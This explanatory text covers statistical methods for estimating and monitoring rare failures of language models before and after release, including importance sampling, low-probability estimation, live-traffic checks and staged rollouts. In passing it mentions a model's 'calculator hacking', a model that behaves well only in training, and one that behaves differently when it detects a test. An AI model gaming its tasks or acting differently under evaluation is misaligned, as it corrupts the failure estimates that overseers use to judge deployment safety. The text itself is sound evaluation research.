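Importance weights can also help a tester find rare failures, because the tester can choose E(x). *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) gives the example of sampling values above 5 from a standard normal distribution. Only about three in ten million draws are that large. Drawing from a distribution that starts at 5 and weighting the results makes nearly every draw useful.

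*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) studies this problem, which it calls *low-probability estimation*. The tester specifies a model, a property of its output and an exact distribution of inputs, then tries to estimate how often an input from that distribution produces an output with that property when random sampling would almost never find one.

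The researchers used three very small language models and eight artificial input distributions, such as random hexadecimal strings and random sequences of English words. The rare event was the model choosing one particular next token, which had a true probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They measured the true probabilities with about 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution, but allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs of the model.

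In one approach, importance sampling, the researchers searched for inputs that made the token more likely, then weighted the results to recover the original probability. Another, *activation extrapolation*, uses the model's internal activity and does not require finding a failure. Its main version splits the activity recorded for each input into two parts, then pairs every first part with every second part. This turns 65,000 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and assumes the two parts are independent.

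Both approaches did better than random sampling, and importance sampling did best. Wu and Hilton still want to develop the other approach for cases where searching for inputs is hopeless. For example, if a model scrambled its input with a secure cryptographic function, nobody could find an input that produced a chosen output, but the output's probability would be easy to calculate by treating the function as random.

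Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to replies instead of queries. They altered a model's internal activity to make harmful replies more common, then weighted each reply by how likely the original model was to write it. For a fixed query, this matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and it estimated elicitation probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 replies. Testers still need to know which queries users will send.

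Low-probability estimation gives an answer only for the specified input distribution. Suppose a model fails on one input in a billion under that distribution. If the inputs that cause the failure are 1,000 times as common in deployment, the failure rate in deployment is one in a million, even if the original estimate was perfect. Wu and Hilton give this kind of change as a reason to study rare outputs, since attackers look for the inputs that cause them.

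The Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton did the work, suggests using an input distribution "wide enough" to give every possible deployed input some probability. This could in principle reveal a model that behaves well only in training. But the more inputs a distribution covers, the less probability it can give each one. If it makes some deployed inputs a million times rarer than in real use, the deployed failure rate could be up to a million times the estimate. Guaranteeing a rate below one in ten million would then require an estimate below one in ten trillion, which is 10,000 times lower than the smallest probability in Wu and Hilton's experiments.

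Replaying past conversations is a more practical version of the same idea. Suppose a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, and a filter can pick out the riskiest 1% of 100 million old conversations. If the filter catches every case, replaying those one million conversations should produce about ten failures. Because the filter kept only 1% of the conversations, each failure is given a hundredth of the weight it would have in a random sample, which brings the estimate back to about one in ten million.

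The weak point is again the conversations that appear clean. The developer could check whether the filter misses any failures by replaying a million of the conversations the filter left out. If none of them failed, that would rule out only failure rates above about three in a million, 30 times the rate the developer is trying to measure.

### What live traffic adds

After release, a developer can compare the forecast with real failures. The forecast for calculator hacking in GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. A developer who grades one reply from each of 10,000 live conversations would expect 0.17 failures based on the forecast, but will find about 3.5 on average.

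With an expected number of μ independent, rare failures, the chance of seeing three or more is

1 − e^(−μ)(1 + μ + μ²/2).

For μ = 0.17, this is about 0.07%, so three failures would be strong evidence that the forecast was too low. At the true rate, the check has a 68% chance of finding at least three. With 20,000 conversations and a threshold of four failures, the chance of detection rises to 92%, and the chance of a false alarm stays below 0.1%.

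The calculation assumes that failures are independent. If failures always came in groups of three, perhaps because one user repeated a request, the chance of a false alarm in the first check would be about 5.5%. Sampling only one conversation per user would reduce this problem. The chance of at least one false alarm also grows with the number of checks. If each check has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm, a developer who checks 20 behaviours every day for two weeks has about a 24% chance of at least one.

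When an alarm shows that the forecast is wrong, the developer has to decide how to revise it. Suppose the original forecast came from 200,000 replays with about 3.4 failures. Adding 10,000 live conversations with 3.5 failures gives a combined rate of 3.3 per 100,000, less than a tenth of the real rate. The combined rate is too low because the simulated sample is much larger than the live one, even though the simulation caused most of the error. Once the two samples clearly disagree, the developer should estimate the rate from live replies alone. That estimate is uncertain at first but improves as more data arrive.

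Live traffic can also reveal failures that nobody predicted. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports a pre-planned audit of about 700,000 replies sampled from traffic 7 to 21 days after GPT-5.4's release. The researchers assumed that the audit would detect any new type of misbehaviour that appeared at least ten times in the sample. If so, it would almost certainly find any type more common than about one in 35,000 replies. The audit found no new types, but it could have missed rarer ones.

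If a failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a sample of 10,000 will contain 0.001 failures on average. To expect 3.5 failures, as in the calculator-hacking check, the developer would have to grade 35 million conversations. A grader that wrongly flagged one in 100,000 would also produce about 350 false reports, which people would need to check.

A very large service has enough traffic for this. ChatGPT receives 2.5 billion messages a day, or ten million about every six minutes. But at that volume, a failure that occurred once in ten million messages would happen about 250 times a day. If a single case could cause a catastrophe, the harm may occur before monitoring produces enough evidence to revise the forecast.

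### Releasing in stages

A staged release gives a developer some live evidence while fewer people are using the model. Suppose a service will produce ten million replies a day at full release, and the developer starts with a random 1% of users. At 35.2 failures per 100,000 replies, the first stage has about 35 failures a day, compared with 3,520 at full release. Grading 10,000 of the first stage's 100,000 daily replies would probably reveal the error in the forecast within a day or two.

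The same stage is far too small for a failure that occurs once in ten million replies. Even if the developer graded every reply, reaching 35 million replies would take 350 days. Starting small still delays the harm, but a few weeks without a failure provide very little evidence about one this rare.

A successful stage also gives limited assurance about a much larger one. If n replies produce no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. At that rate, the next n replies would contain three failures on average, and a stage ten times as large would contain 30. Increasing access gradually limits how many failures each new stage could produce, provided the developer waits for the results of each stage before starting the next.

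Early users, such as volunteers and paying customers, may also use the model differently from the public, and attackers may not have access yet. Choosing early users at random helps with ordinary differences between users, and reweighting can correct for known kinds of query that are too common or too rare in the early traffic. Neither method can show what will happen once a working jailbreak spreads among millions of people.

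### Changes in shares and changes in rates

A simple formula shows how much reweighting can correct. For each kind of query k, let eₖ be its share of the test and dₖ its share of deployed traffic. Let rₖ be the failure rate in the test and sₖ the rate in deployment. Then

real rate − test rate = Σ(dₖ − eₖ)rₖ + Σdₖ(sₖ − rₖ),

where Σ means the sum over all kinds. Reweighting removes the first sum, which comes from differences in the shares. It does nothing about the second, which comes from differences in how often the model fails on a given kind.

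In the two-kind example, reweighting corrects the rate from 0.5% to 0.01%. Suppose attackers then learn to make B queries succeed 20% of the time instead of 1%. The real rate becomes 0.2%, or 20 times the corrected forecast, even though B's share of queries is as expected. To allow for this before release, the tester has to measure how often whole campaigns succeed.

A model that behaves differently when it detects a test causes the same kind of error, because the test gives the wrong failure rate rₖ. Live monitoring can measure the real rate if the grader can detect the failure. When users find a new use for the model, the tester has no rₖ for it. Live data can reveal the new use and its share of traffic, but to learn its failure rate the developer must then test it or wait for failures.
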